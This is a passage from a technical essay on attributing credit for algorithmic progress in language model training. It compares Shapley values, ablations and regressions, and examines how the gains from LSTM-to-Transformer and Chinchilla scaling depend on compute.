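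- Remove one innovation at a time from the recipe that has both.
- Add one at a time to the old recipe, in the order of invention.
- Average over all orders, which gives the Shapley value. Because gains multiply, the average uses logarithms. A is worth a factor of 4 if it comes first and 2 if it comes second, so its Shapley value is $\frac12(\ln 4 + \ln 2) = \ln 2.83$.

| Method | Credit to A | Credit to B | Product |
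|---|---|---|---|
| Remove one at a time | 2× | 1.5× | 3× |
| Historical order, A first | 4× | 1.5× | 6× |
| Historical order, B first | 2× | 3× | 6× |
| Shapley value | 2.83× | 2.12× | 6× |

Removing one innovation at a time understates the importance of both, because their gains partly overlap. The historical credits multiply to the right total, but A's log share is 77% if it came first and 39% if it came second, while its Shapley share is 58% in either order.

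The removal figure is most useful to a developer deciding whether to drop A from a current recipe. The historical figure measures how much A advanced the field when it appeared. The Shapley value makes most sense when the order of invention was largely accidental.

Innovations can also depend on each other. If neither A nor B helped alone but together they gave a 6-fold gain, removing either one would lose the whole gain, so the two removal gains would multiply to 36. The historical method would give all the credit to the later innovation, and the Shapley value would give each a factor of 2.45. A product of removal gains below the joint gain is therefore a sign of overlap, and a product above it is a sign of dependence.

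### Gains that don't multiply

Gundlach and colleagues ran ablations on a small Transformer with 3.6 million parameters. They tried at least three learning rates for each variant and compared the compute needed to reach a loss of 5.3, the lowest that every variant could reach. They also trained a "Retro" Transformer with four post-2017 changes reverted together:

- normalisation, which rescales the numbers passing between layers
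- position encoding, which represents word order
- the activation function, which determines how a unit responds to its input
- the learning-rate schedule, which sets how large the parameter adjustments are at each stage of training

| Change | Gain on its own | Share of log gain | Gain after shrinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normalisation | 2.04× | 56% | 1.17× |
| Position encoding | 1.44× | 29% | 1.09× |
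| Activation function | 1.17× | 12% | 1.04× |
| Learning-rate schedule | 1.03× | 3% | 1.01× |
| All four multiplied | 3.55× | 100% | 1.33× |

(The normalisation figure combines two measured gains, 1.87 and 1.09. The paper gives the schedule's gain only as under 5%, and 1.03 is what the total of 3.55 implies. The last column applies a correction described below.)

The four gains multiply to 3.55, but the modern Transformer was only 1.33 times as efficient as the Retro one. The modern Transformer's gain over an LSTM was 7.9, compared with the 21.7 predicted by multiplying the individual gains.

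These two comparisons provide nearly the same evidence. The 21.7 is the product of the four gains and the roughly 6-fold gain from going from the LSTM to the Retro Transformer. Both predictions are too high by a factor of about 2.7, and the excess comes from the four smaller changes. The comparison with the LSTM therefore doesn't show whether the Transformer itself overlaps with other innovations.

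The size of the discrepancy is also uncertain. The figures of 1.33 and 7.9 come from curves fitted to models of many sizes. In a footnote, the corresponding figures from individual training curves are 2.7 and 5.9. The one-at-a-time gains also seem to come from individual curves, so 2.7 is the fairer figure to compare with 3.55. The fitted curves also use only runs of at least $10^{16}$ FLOP, whereas a Transformer reaches a loss of 5.3 with about $10^{15}$. If 2.7 is right, multiplying the individual gains overstates the total by a factor of 1.3.

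Gundlach and colleagues measured the gains mainly by reverting parts of a modern recipe. Gains measured this way that multiply to more than the total gain are a sign that the innovations depend on each other. Gundlach and colleagues call the gains "sub-multiplicative", which suggests overlap, but their own explanation fits dependence better. They compare the ablations to putting a Model T engine into a modern car, where it might run worse than in the original because the other parts don't suit it. Similarly, the Adam optimiser (a method for adjusting parameters) helps Transformers, but most of the best LSTMs used other optimisers. Testing for overlap would require adding each change separately to the Retro recipe.

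Estimates of the gain from a single innovation also vary between studies. Gundlach and colleagues measured a 44% gain from rotary position encoding and compare it with 70% in Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025), *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, and 10% to 30% in 2021 tests by Biderman and colleagues. Gundlach and colleagues expect the gain to depend on how much text the model reads at once, which was only 128 tokens in their experiments.

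### Shrinking each gain in proportion

To make the individual gains agree with the joint gain, Gundlach and colleagues shrink each one in proportion to its logarithm. If the separate gains are $g_1, \dots, g_n$ and the measured joint gain is $G$, each innovation receives

$$g_i^{\,s}, \qquad s = \frac{\ln G}{\ln g_1 + \dots + \ln g_n}$$

For the four changes, $s = \ln 1.33 / \ln 3.55 \approx 0.225$, which gives the last column of the table. Scaling by $s$ changes the total log gain but keeps each innovation's share the same as in the separate ablations.

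A Shapley split can also change the shares, though in the invented example with A and B it nearly agrees with proportional shrinking. Shrinking the separate gains proportionally gives A 2.72 and B 2.21, while the Shapley values are 2.83 and 2.12. The combined gain is smaller than the product of the separate gains by a factor of 2. The Shapley value removes half of that factor (in logarithms) from each innovation, while proportional shrinking removes more from the larger one.

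The difference is larger if a third innovation, C, gives a 5-fold gain regardless of what else is in the recipe. The joint gain of all three is then 30, compared with a product of 60.

| Innovation | Gain on its own | Proportional shrinking | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4× | 3.16× | 2.83× |
| B | 3× | 2.49× | 2.12× |
| C | 5× | 3.81× | 5× |

Proportional shrinking reduces C's credit even when only A and B overlap. If normalisation and activation functions caused the whole discrepancy in the real experiment, proportional shrinking would still reduce position encoding's credit from 1.44 to 1.09.

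A Shapley split of the four changes needs all 16 combinations, and Gundlach and colleagues trained roughly six of them. The other ten would have taken little compute at this size, since the paper's final experiments took only three days on eight GPUs. The proportional method is a reasonable stopgap, but its shares still come from the separate ablations.

They also don't apply the correction everywhere. To estimate all progress at small scale, they multiply 7.9 by figures from other studies for mixture-of-experts designs (2), better datasets (3) and better tokenizers (1.6), and get 75.8. If gains don't multiply within their own experiments, they probably don't multiply here either, so 75.8 is likely too high. The Dwarkesh Podcast experiment supports this, because its separate gains from data and model recipes also multiply to more than the joint gain.

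### The cost of testing every combination

For $n$ innovations, a Shapley split requires $2^n$ trained models, one for each subset. Removing innovations one at a time, or adding them in historical order, requires only $n+1$. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) lists 36 pre-training innovations in just two systems, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Testing every subset of these would take about 69 billion models, not counting repeats with different learning rates or random starting points.

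The simplest way to train fewer models is to average over a random sample of orders. One order of 36 innovations needs 35 new models, so 100 orders need at most 3,500. If an innovation's log gain varies between orders with a standard deviation of 0.3, the average over 100 orders has a standard error of 0.03, or about 3%.

A fractional factorial design takes even less compute because it tests only a carefully chosen subset of the combinations, but it can't measure some of the more complicated interactions. *Auto-Configuring Scientific Simulators with Lightweight Coding-Agent Adapters* (2026) used one to test four aids for AI agents that set up scientific simulations, with 8 combinations instead of 16. Such a design separates each aid's average effect from the interactions between pairs. If innovations interact only in pairs, that average effect equals the Shapley value, so eight models would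 be enough for Gundlach and colleagues' four changes. However, *Statistical Aspects of SHAP* (2022) points out that researchers rarely know in advance which interactions are zero.

Another approach replaces most of the training runs with predictions from a statistical model, called a surrogate. *HyperSHAP* (2025) defines an "ablation game" that evaluates the effect of switching each subset of training settings from default to tuned values. One could compare the Retro and modern Transformers in a similar way. *Dynamic Hyperparameter Importance for Efficient Multi-Objective Optimization* (2026) uses the HyperSHAP software with a surrogate, and samples 10,000 subsets when there are more than 14 settings. This works well if the surrogate is accurate, but fitting one requires many real runs with varied settings, which nobody has for frontier models.

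Switching off parts of a trained model avoids retraining, but the results can be misleading. *TopoSHAP* (2026) trained networks with all 64 subsets of six components, in 12 settings and with three random seeds. It compared the resulting Shapley values with those from switching off the same components in a single trained network. The correlation was only 0.23, or 0.32 with a different scoring method. Part of the disagreement comes from differences in test data and scoring, but a trained network can also rely heavily on a component that it would have learned to do without if the component had been absent during training.

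No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have computed Shapley values over named pre-training innovations such as rotary encoding or the Transformer. The nearest examples are small. *SaSi* (2025) computes them for two training techniques in a program that finds particles in microscope images, which requires only the four possible combinations of those techniques. *Tensor Network Datamodels for Training Data Attribution* (2026) trains a toy model on all 256 combinations of eight groups of training data.

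### A regression term for the Transformer

Ho and colleagues estimated the Transformer's contribution without running experiments, by adding a constant for Transformers to their regression. They used the regression to predict the loss of a Transformer and of a non-Transformer with the same parameters and data, then calculated how much compute would make up the difference. Across 100 bootstrap resamples, the median compute-equivalent gain was 7.2 (95% interval 3.3 to 45.7).

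The Transformer accounts for about a fifth of algorithmic progress at the central estimate, and its share ranges from 12% to 38% across the interval. For a training run of $10^{22}$ FLOP instead of $10^{25}$, the estimated gain is 6.6.

The constant measures the average difference between Transformers and other models after controlling for date, size and data. It therefore includes the effect of any other technique that Transformer developers used more often than their contemporaries. It may also miss part of the Transformer's value, because Ho and colleagues didn't control for context length, and Transformers may benefit more from long contexts. They add that if the Transformer made it easier to use large amounts of compute, some of the gains from scaling are also due to it.

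Extending this method to dozens of innovations would be hard. Developers often adopt several together, and a regression can't separate innovations that nearly always appear in the same models. With about 230 models, most of the estimated constants would be too imprecise to use.

(Gundlach and colleagues cite Ho and colleagues for a 60-fold gain from the change to Transformers. That appears to be the 61-fold gain in machine translation that Hernandez and Brown measured, which Ho and colleagues quote in their preprint alongside their own 7.2.)

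### Shapley values for competing algorithms

Researchers have applied Shapley values to algorithms in other areas of computer science. Rahwan and Michalak (2013) proposed them for algorithm portfolios, which are collections of programs with different strengths on the same kind of problem. *Using the Shapley Value to Analyze Algorithm Portfolios* (Fréchette, Kotthoff and colleagues, 2016) applied them to solvers from four logical satisfiability (SAT) competitions held between 2009 and 2014.

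They scored a portfolio on each problem by its best solver, with one point for a solution and a tiny bonus for speed. A solver that joins the portfolio first contributes its own score, and one that joins last contributes the points the portfolio would lose without it. The Shapley value averages a solver's contribution over every order in which the solvers could join.

In the 2014 crafted track, two versions of the solver Riss each solved 172 problems. Removing either one would not have reduced the number of problems solved collectively, because the other solved the same problems, but each had a Shapley value of 6.9. In the 2013 application track, a solver called minipure ranked third from last on its own, with 156 problems solved, but second by Shapley value. It did well on problems that few other solvers could solve.

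This analysis needed no extra experiments. A portfolio scores as well as its best member on each problem, so running every solver once is enough to calculate the score of every possible portfolio. Training innovations are different because each combination, such as rotary encoding with a new activation function, requires training a new model. Adding solvers to a portfolio also can't increase the gain from adding another, though it may reduce it, so the kind of interaction that Gundlach and colleagues describe can't occur.

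### Credit that follows the order of invention

Kotthoff, Fréchette and colleagues (2018) argue in *Quantifying Algorithmic Improvements over Time* that the ordinary Shapley value is unfair to older algorithms, because an early breakthrough solver shares credit with later ones that solve the same problems, even if they are refinements of it. Their temporal Shapley value averages only over orders in which algorithms are added by date of invention, with those from the same period added in any order.

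They illustrate this with three problems and four algorithms:

| Algorithm | Year | Problems solved | Alone | Removed | Shapley | Temporal Shapley |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2016 | 1 and 2 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 2015 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 3 | 2015 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 4 | 2017 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Algorithm 1 is the best on its own, but by 2016 the other two had already solved both of the problems it solves, so its temporal value is zero. Kotthoff and colleagues prove that their formula is the only one that satisfies versions of Shapley's conditions adapted to a timeline. The main change is to symmetry, which now applies only to algorithms from the same period.

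They tested it on three histories:

- Quicksort, a sorting method from 1961. The 2009 dual-pivot version is the fastest and also ranks first by the ordinary Shapley value. By temporal value, the 1961 version with a random pivot ranks first and the dual-pivot version ranks in the middle.
- SAT competitions from 2007 to 2014, with 121 solvers. In the random track, the 2014 solver dimetheus falls from first by Shapley value to ninth by temporal value. Two 2007 solvers, March-KS and KCNFS, rise sharply.
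- The MiniZinc challenge for constraint solvers, from 2014 to 2016. LCG-Glucose, a 2016 entry, falls from first to 13th, and OR-Tools, from 2014, rises from sixth to first.

The competition rankings depend partly on when the records begin. The earliest entrants get credit for every problem they solve, including any that older programs could have solved. This probably helps explain why most of the top MiniZinc solvers by temporal value come from the first year. Kotthoff and colleagues also conclude that progress slowed in both fields. That may be true, but a fixed set of test problems leaves less to gain as solvers improve.

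For training innovations, the temporal version would also take much less compute, because it uses only combinations that include all innovations from earlier periods. The table assumes four new innovations each year.

| Innovations | Removal or strict historical order | Temporal Shapley | Ordinary Shapley |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 5 models | 16 | 16 |
| 12 | 13 | 46 | 4,096 |
| 36 | 37 | 136 | 69 billion |

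Training 136 small models is feasible and would avoid having to decide which of two innovations from the same year came first. The result would still depend on the starting recipe, and an innovation that helped only after a later invention would get too little credit. Innovations are also hard to date, because an idea can exist for years before anybody uses it in a large model.

The nanoGPT speedrun already comes close to this on a small scale. Contestants try to train a small language model to a fixed loss as quickly as possible on eight graphics processors, and METR (2026), which evaluates AI systems, notes that the speedrun has a public history of contributions. Measuring each improvement against the previous record gives credit in historical order with no extra work. In *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, Gundlach had Anthropic's Claude model sort the gains into categories, and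 the largest category was changes to the network's design. However, the speedrun measures time rather than FLOP, so a faster way of running the same calculations also earns credit, although it wouldn't change a compute-equivalent gain.

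## When an algorithm's benefit depends on scale

The ablations above measure each innovation at a single model size, which is enough only if the gain is the same at every size. If the gain changes with training compute, a figure such as "a 7-fold gain" applies to one scale of training run, and anyone using a method that needs a single figure has to choose the scale.

### A gain that varies with compute

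Gundlach and colleagues replace the single compute-equivalent gain with a function $f$. If the old algorithm uses compute $C$, the new one reaches the same performance with $C/f(C)$. The ordinary gain is the value of $f$ at one $C$. An innovation is scale-independent if $f$ is constant and scale-dependent otherwise.

Suppose that reducible loss is $A_0 C^{-\gamma_0}$ under the old algorithm and $A_1 C^{-\gamma_1}$ under the new one. Setting the two losses equal gives

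$$f(C) = \left(\frac{A_0}{A_1}\right)^{1/\gamma_1} C^{\,1-\gamma_0/\gamma_1}$$

If the exponents are the same, $C$ drops out and the gain is constant. If the new algorithm has a larger exponent, its gain grows without limit as compute grows.

### The LSTM against the Transformer

To find out whether exponents differ between LSTMs and Transformers, Gundlach and colleagues trained both at many sizes, from 1.6 million parameters up to 20 million for the LSTMs and 29 million for the Transformers. All the models used the same web text and tokenizer. For each design, they tuned the learning rate at 11 widths and used the trend to set it for other sizes. They gave each model 40 tokens per parameter, twice the usual recommendation, so that no run would stop before its most efficient point. Then they fitted a power law to the lowest loss each design reached at each level of compute, assuming an irreducible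 loss of 1.9.

| Model | Scaling exponent $\gamma$ | Coefficient $A$ |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM (one layer) | 0.067 | 39.7 |
| Retro Transformer | 0.089 | 74.9 |
| Modern Transformer | 0.093 | 86.2 |

The two Transformers scale almost identically, so the gain from the four changes that separate them is nearly constant. The LSTM's exponent is clearly lower. Putting the coefficients of the LSTM and the modern Transformer into the formula gives $f(C) \approx 0.00024\,C^{0.28}$, which nearly doubles with every tenfold increase in the LSTM's compute.

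| LSTM's compute (FLOP) | Transformer's compute for the same loss | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| $10^{16}$ | $1.4 \times 10^{15}$ | 7 |
| $10^{17}$ | $7.4 \times 10^{15}$ | 14 |
| $10^{19}$ | $2.0 \times 10^{17}$ | 49 |
| $10^{22}$ | $3.0 \times 10^{19}$ | 340 |

The experiments stop at around $10^{17}$ FLOP, so the last two rows are extrapolations.

*Scaling Laws for Acoustic Models* (Droppo and Elibol, 2021) independently found an effect in the same direction for speech, using models trained to predict the next moments of sound in 23,000 hours of voice commands. The scaling exponent was 0.167 for LSTMs and 0.197 for Transformers, so the Transformer's compute-equivalent gain grows about 1.4-fold for each tenfold increase in the LSTM's compute. The Transformer was better only at larger sizes.

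The evidence is mixed. Gundlach and colleagues cite two earlier studies that found little difference in exponents between architectures, although both varied the amount of data instead of compute. One compared LSTMs with another recurrent design, and the other compared LSTM–Transformer hybrids with pure Transformers in translation.

The LSTM might also do better with more careful tuning. Researchers spent years learning how to scale Transformers but have published very little on scaling LSTMs. Gundlach and colleagues checked a two-layer LSTM, which did worse at every size, and found that dropout (randomly switching off units during training) raised the loss from 5.9 to 6.5. But they may have held the LSTM back by cutting off its training signal after 32 tokens, a setting from an older study, while the Transformer could learn from links across all 128 tokens of its input.

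The result also depends on which LSTM is used. *xLSTM Scaling Laws* (2025) compares Transformers with xLSTM, a modernised LSTM, and finds that xLSTM performs better for the same compute. For a given amount of compute, the best xLSTM has more parameters than the best Transformer but trains on a similar number of tokens. The LSTM's low exponent is therefore a property of one old recipe and may not hold for recurrent networks in general.

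### Splitting compute between parameters and text

The other strongly scale-dependent innovation, Chinchilla scaling, changed how training compute is divided between model size and text, not the design of the network. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI recommended using most of any extra compute for a larger model. In 2022 Hoffmann and colleagues, who trained the Chinchilla model, found that the model and its training text should grow at similar rates. When compute grows by a factor $g$, Kaplan's rule multiplies the parameters by $g^{0.73}$ and the text by only $g^{0.27}$. Hoffmann's rule multiplies them by $g^{0.45}$ and $g^{0.55}$.

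Gundlach and colleagues calculated the gain instead of running experiments. They assumed that Hoffmann's scaling law is correct and used it to predict the loss under Kaplan's and Hoffmann's rules. The data term in that law falls as $D^{-0.28}$. It therefore falls only as $C^{-0.076}$ under Kaplan's rule, while the whole reducible loss falls as $C^{-0.154}$ under Hoffmann's rule. At large scale, a model built by Kaplan's rule has too little training text.

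Their formula gives these gains from switching rules:

| Training compute (FLOP) | Gain from rebalancing |
|---|---|
| $10^{16}$ | 2.6 |
| $10^{19}$ | 1.0 |
| $1.3 \times 10^{22}$ | 3.7 |
| $10^{25}$ | 46 |

The gain falls before it rises. The two rules nearly agree around $10^{19}$ FLOP. Below that, Kaplan's rule makes the model too small, and above it, too large. (For runs above about $10^{23}$ FLOP, Gundlach and colleagues offer a simpler power law, but at $10^{23}$ it gives a gain of 3.0 where the full formula gives 7.3.)

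Ho and colleagues made a similar calculation and found a gain of 1.75 at the scale of GPT-2 and 4 at the scale of PaLM, a 2022 Google model with 540 billion parameters. At PaLM's compute, about $2.5 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP, the formula of Gundlach and colleagues gives roughly 26, about six times as large. The gain grows with scale in both calculations, but its size probably differs because Ho and colleagues took the loss under Kaplan's rule from Kaplan's own scaling law.

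### Reconstructing a decade of progress

Gundlach and colleagues then combined their estimates for a training run of $1.3 \times 10^{22}$ FLOP, which they use as the 2023 budget:

- The change from the LSTM to a Transformer built by Kaplan's rule gives a gain of 352.
- Rebalancing parameters and text gives 3.7.
- The scale-independent innovations give about 2.6. This is roughly 1.33 for the four later changes to the Transformer, multiplied by 2 for mixture-of-experts designs, which use only part of the network for each token.

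The total is about 3,360, and the two scale-dependent innovations together make up 1,309 of it, or 88% in logarithms.

The fitted curves for the LSTM and the Retro Transformer already imply a gain of about 1,400 at this compute, close to 1,309. The 3.7 for rebalancing therefore seems to be part of the measured gap between the two designs, with 352 as the remainder. If so, a different estimate for rebalancing would move credit between the two innovations without changing the total. Some of the gain from these "scale-dependent" innovations was also available at small scale. The Retro Transformer was already about 6 times as efficient as the LSTM in the smallest comparisons, which is about a quarter of the 1,309 in logarithms.

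The paper compares its 3,360 with the 22,000 that Ho and colleagues estimated, a 6.5-fold gap. But the 22,000 covers 2014 to 2023, while the 3,360, described as growth of 2.1-fold a year, covers 2012 to 2023. At the 2.83-fold a year implied by an 8-month doubling time, eleven years would give about 93,000, and the gap would be 28-fold. The result also depends on the compute chosen. Years before 2023, the largest models had already passed $1.3 \times 10^{22}$ FLOP, and by the same extrapolation the LSTM-to-Transformer gain would be about nine times larger at $10^{25}$. The reconstruction can come out well below or above the regression's estimate, so it isn't strong confirmation of that estimate.

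The uncertainty in the exponents is larger still. Gundlach and colleagues changed the gap between the LSTM's exponent and the Transformer's by 25% in either direction. If the curves keep their measured values at $10^{16}$ FLOP, the total ranges from 485 to 35,860. If the coefficient $A$ stays fixed instead, the total ranges from 17 to 2.16 million, but this also changes the predicted losses at scales where they have measurements, so the narrower range is more sensible.

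The range is wide because the LSTM's curve is shallow. Its loss falls as $C^{-0.067}$, so converting a ratio of losses into a ratio of compute means raising it to the power of $1/0.067$, or about 15. A 1% error in the ratio of losses becomes a 16% error in the gain. The statistical error in each exponent is at most 0.001, much less than the 25% change, but Gundlach and colleagues expect tuning and the choice of data to matter more. In every case they tried, the two scale-dependent innovations account for most of the progress, so their main qualitative result holds.

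### Progress relative to which algorithm?

Scale dependence also makes the rate of progress depend on the reference algorithm. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of mixture-of-experts Transformers that differ only in compute, which grows at a steady rate. The models' gain over LSTMs grows by about 63% a year, but their gain over ordinary Transformers is always 2x, so progress measured against ordinary Transformers is 0% a year.

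The 63% comes from the exponents. To match a Transformer, an LSTM needs compute proportional to the Transformer's compute raised to $0.093/0.067 \approx 1.39$. The gain is therefore proportional to the Transformer's compute raised to 0.39, so when compute grows about 3.5-fold a year, the gain grows 63% a year. This growth requires no new inventions, so a forecaster who measures algorithmic progress against LSTMs could see it continue for years after researchers stopped finding useful ideas.

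The 0% estimate is less certain because it assumes that mixture-of-experts gives a 2-fold gain at every scale, a figure Gundlach and colleagues took from other studies. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026) cites two scaling studies that found gains of 7-fold at $10^{22}$ FLOP and 20-fold at $10^{20}$, both growing with compute. The two studies disagree about the size of the gain, but if either is right, progress measured against ordinary Transformers would also be positive for this series.

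One remedy is to hold compute fixed. Using figures from an earlier version of the same experiments, Forethought compares a 21,400-fold gain between 2017 and 2025 along the growing compute frontier (doubling about every 7 months) with a 155-fold gain at a constant $10^{18}$ FLOP (doubling about every 13 months). The 13-month figure applies only to $10^{18}$ FLOP, and nearly all of that gain comes from the Transformer, so progress at fixed compute has been much slower since the Transformer.

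Scale dependence matters for proposals to cap the size of training runs. One proposal that Forethought discusses would set a limit of $10^{24}$ FLOP and also restrict algorithmic research, on the assumption that the compute needed for a given capability falls 3-fold every year. If most of that fall came from innovations that only help at large scale, the cap would hold back progress for longer than this assumption implies, and there would be less need to restrict research.

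### Testing innovations at two sizes

Sanderson and colleagues draw a more cautious conclusion about limits on compute because they think some innovations help at any scale. They divide innovations into "compute-dependent" ones, whose main benefits appear with large budgets, and "compute-independent" ones. They class the Transformer as compute-dependent and estimate its gain at 20-fold to 50-fold, based on translation results in the 2017 paper that introduced it. In those results, the best earlier system needed $7.7 \times 10^{19}$ FLOP and a small Transformer needed $3.3 \times 10^{18}$, a factor of 23. This estimate measures the gain at only one scale, so it can't show whether the gain grows with scale.

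They also tested several innovations on two sizes of a GPT-2-style model, training each for 50,000 steps. They measured each gain as the number of steps the baseline took divided by the number the changed model needed to reach the same loss. Attention is the part of a Transformer that relates each token to earlier ones. Multi-query attention shares some of its calculations, and sparse attention skips some of the earlier tokens.

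| Innovation | Classified as | Gain, 50 million parameters | Gain, 110 million parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-query attention | Dependent | 0.67 | 0.93 |
| Sparse attention | Dependent | 0.52 | 0.96 |
| Layer normalisation | Independent | 1.84 | 1.42 |
| Rotary position encoding | Independent | 1.87 | 1.35 |
| Layer normalisation, rotary encoding and FlashAttention | Independent | 3.48 | 1.80 |

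(FlashAttention is a faster way of running the same attention calculation, so it saves time and almost no FLOP.)

The table is better evidence for scale dependence than for the classification. The combined gain of the "independent" innovations fell from 3.48 to 1.80 when the model roughly doubled in size, or by about half in logarithms. Sanderson and colleagues describe this as a slightly smaller benefit, but if the trend continued, the gain would soon disappear. That is unlikely for rotary encoding, which developers still use in large models, so the measurements are probably noisy. Short training runs at two nearby sizes can't show a reliable trend.

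Two entries also look wrong. In the larger model, sparse attention and multi-query attention reached losses of 3.418 and 3.535, both lower than the baseline's 3.542. Both therefore reached the baseline's final loss within the 50,000 steps, so by the definition above their gains should be at least 1, not 0.96 and 0.93.

Gains can also shrink or reverse at scale. Forethought cites a study in which filtering the training text helped at small compute but hurt at large compute. An ablation at one small size would measure a benefit from filtering that disappears in a large training run.

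### What the regression can detect

The standard regression can't represent this, because its time trends are the same for small and large models. In that regression, a year of progress multiplies effective compute by the same factor for a model trained with $10^{17}$ FLOP as for one trained with $10^{25}$.

Ho and colleagues were aware of the problem. They warn that some innovations may stop helping at larger scales and that recent ones might do little for small models. They also say that they never directly observe a 22,000-fold gain in their data. Three of their 15 forms of the equation let the exponents change. These are the lowest cross-validation errors from the preprint:

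| Version | How technique improves | Test error |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred (model 7) | Time trends, fixed exponents | 0.0486 |
| Model 13 | Time trends, separate exponents for Transformers | 0.0501 |
| Model 14 | Exponents change with the date, no other trend | 0.0630 |
| Model 15 | Time trends, and exponents change with the date | 0.0486 |
| Comparison | No improvement | 0.0631 |

Letting exponents change doesn't improve the predictions. Model 14, in which changing exponents are the only source of progress, fits no better than a model with no progress. Ho and colleagues conclude that progress through exponents was negligible, which seems to contradict the experiments. But several features of the equations and the data would hide a real difference in exponents.

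The equations measure parameters and data relative to the smallest values in the dataset, so changing an exponent has no effect at those values. Model 14 therefore allows no progress for the smallest models. Under Model 13, a Transformer and an LSTM from the same date perform equally well at the smallest size, although the Transformer was well ahead at that size in the experiments of Gundlach and colleagues. A poor fit could come from these restrictions rather than from the exponents.

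As printed, models 14 and 15 may also be unable to detect a drift in the exponents. They add a constant times $\log Y$ to each exponent, where $Y$ is the year. If $Y$ is the calendar year, $\log Y$ grows by only 0.005 between 2012 and 2023, so the fitted constants, which are between 0.001 and 0.01, would change the exponents by less than 0.0001. A constant of about 5 would be needed to produce the gap between the LSTM and the modern Transformer. If the code instead counts years from the start of the dataset, the same constants would allow a change of up to about 0.02, which isn't negligible next to a fitted exponent of 0.068. Either way, the small constants are weak evidence that the exponents stayed the same.

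Ho and colleagues left out the irreducible loss, so their exponents describe the total loss. This hides most of the gap between the LSTM and Transformer exponents. If we add the irreducible loss of 1.9 back to the fitted curves of Gundlach and colleagues and treat the total as a power law between $10^{16}$ and $10^{22}$ FLOP, the exponents are about 0.035 for the LSTM and 0.041 for the Transformer. The gap shrinks from 0.026 to 0.006.

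The remaining dependence on scale is easily hidden by noise. On the same curves, the Transformer's total loss is 11% below the LSTM's at $10^{16}$ FLOP and 17% below at $10^{22}$. An equation with a constant 14% reduction would be off by less than 0.18 at either end, which is smaller than the regression's typical error of about 0.22 for a single model.

Finally, nobody trained LSTMs with very large budgets after the Transformer arrived, so the data have few large LSTMs to compare with large Transformers. When compute grows steadily with the date, the growing advantage of a better exponent looks just like a time trend. The regression therefore records the gain but treats it as available at every scale. (This is separate from the selection bias that Whitfill describes, and would remain even if every laboratory had the same technique.)

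The regression and the experiments can therefore both be accurate about the frontier, where most of the compute goes. But the regression's doubling time poorly predicts how much someone with a small, fixed budget gains from better algorithms.

### A worked example

The following example, which isn't from any of these papers, applies the Shapley method to the fitted curves of Gundlach and colleagues. It extrapolates the curves about five orders of magnitude beyond their experiments, so it illustrates the methods and isn't an estimate of real progress. The earlier model is an LSTM trained with $10^{16}$ FLOP, and the later one is a modern Transformer trained with $10^{22}$ FLOP.

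| Reducible loss | $10^{16}$ FLOP | $10^{22}$ FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 3.36 | 1.33 |
| Transformer | 2.80 | 0.78 |

Physical compute grew by a factor of $10^6$. Finding the algorithm's log share requires expressing its gain as an equivalent increase in compute, and there are two natural ways to do this.

- In LSTM units, the LSTM would need $3.2 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP to match the final loss of 0.78. The algorithmic gain is about 3,200, and its log share is $3.51/9.51$, or 37%.
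- In Transformer units, the Transformer would need only $1.4 \times 10^{15}$ FLOP to match the initial loss of 3.36. The gain is about 7, and its log share is $0.85/6.85$, or 12%.

The two calculations differ by a factor of three, though neither contains a mistake. They would agree if the innovation's gain were constant. The two-factor Shapley formula given earlier assumed that performance depends only on effective compute, but here no single measure of effective compute determines performance.

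The Shapley value doesn't need a reference algorithm. Switching to the Transformer lowers the reducible loss by 0.56 at both $10^{16}$ and $10^{22}$ FLOP. The total fall from the switch and the added compute is 2.59, so the algorithm's share is 22% whichever change comes first. Measured this way, the Transformer's benefit doesn't seem to depend on compute.

The Transformer's benefit, measured in logarithms, depends on scale. It reduces the loss by 17% at the small scale and 42% at the large one, which are log reductions of 0.18 and 0.54 out of a total of 1.47. The Transformer's share of the total is therefore 12% if it is introduced before the increase in scale and 37% if it is introduced after. Its Shapley share is the average of the two, 25%.

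These match the 12% and 37% in the two log shares because, with power laws, choosing a reference algorithm is the same as choosing whether the algorithm change or the compute increase comes first. Measuring progress in Transformer units compares the two designs before compute grows, while measuring it in LSTM units compares them afterward. The Shapley value of log loss is therefore the average of the results from the two references.

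### Reporting the interaction

An interaction is the part of a gain that appears only when two factors change together. If $v(a)$ is the gain from the new algorithm alone, $v(c)$ the gain from more compute alone, and $v(a,c)$ the gain from both, the interaction is

$$I = v(a,c) - v(a) - v(c)$$

With two factors, the Shapley value gives each one its separate gain plus half the interaction, so the algorithm gets $v(a) + I/2$. The next table shows the example on three scales, as shares of the total gain. (Perplexity again uses an irreducible loss of 1.9, and some rows are off by one because of rounding.)

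| Measure | Algorithm first | Algorithm last | Shapley share | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reducible loss | 22% | 22% | 22% | 0% |
| Log of reducible loss | 12% | 37% | 25% | +24% |
| Perplexity | 46% | 6% | 26% | −40% |

The Shapley share barely changes, but the interaction ranges from −40% to +24%. On the log scale, the new algorithm and the extra compute reinforce each other. In perplexity they overlap, because the small LSTM's perplexity of 193 is so high that either change alone lowers it a lot. Someone who saw only the Shapley column would think the choice of measurement scale hardly matters, and wouldn't know that the algorithm's benefit depends on the amount of compute.

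For log loss, the interaction also has a simple formula:

$$I = (\gamma_1 - \gamma_0)\,\ln\frac{C_1}{C_0}$$

where $C_0$ and $C_1$ are the earlier and later compute budgets. It's zero when the exponents are equal and otherwise grows with the budget. This makes log loss the best of the three scales for detecting a scale-dependent innovation, since the interaction is zero exactly when the compute-equivalent gain is constant.

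A clearer report would give the three parts of the gain separately. In the example, on the log scale, the new algorithm alone accounts for 12% of the gain, more compute alone for 63%, and the interaction between them for 24%. Whether the interaction counts as algorithmic progress depends on the question. A regulator asking what a laboratory could have achieved with a fixed budget should leave it out. A company that planned to scale up anyway could reasonably credit it to the algorithm, because without the Transformer the larger budget would have produced a smaller gain.

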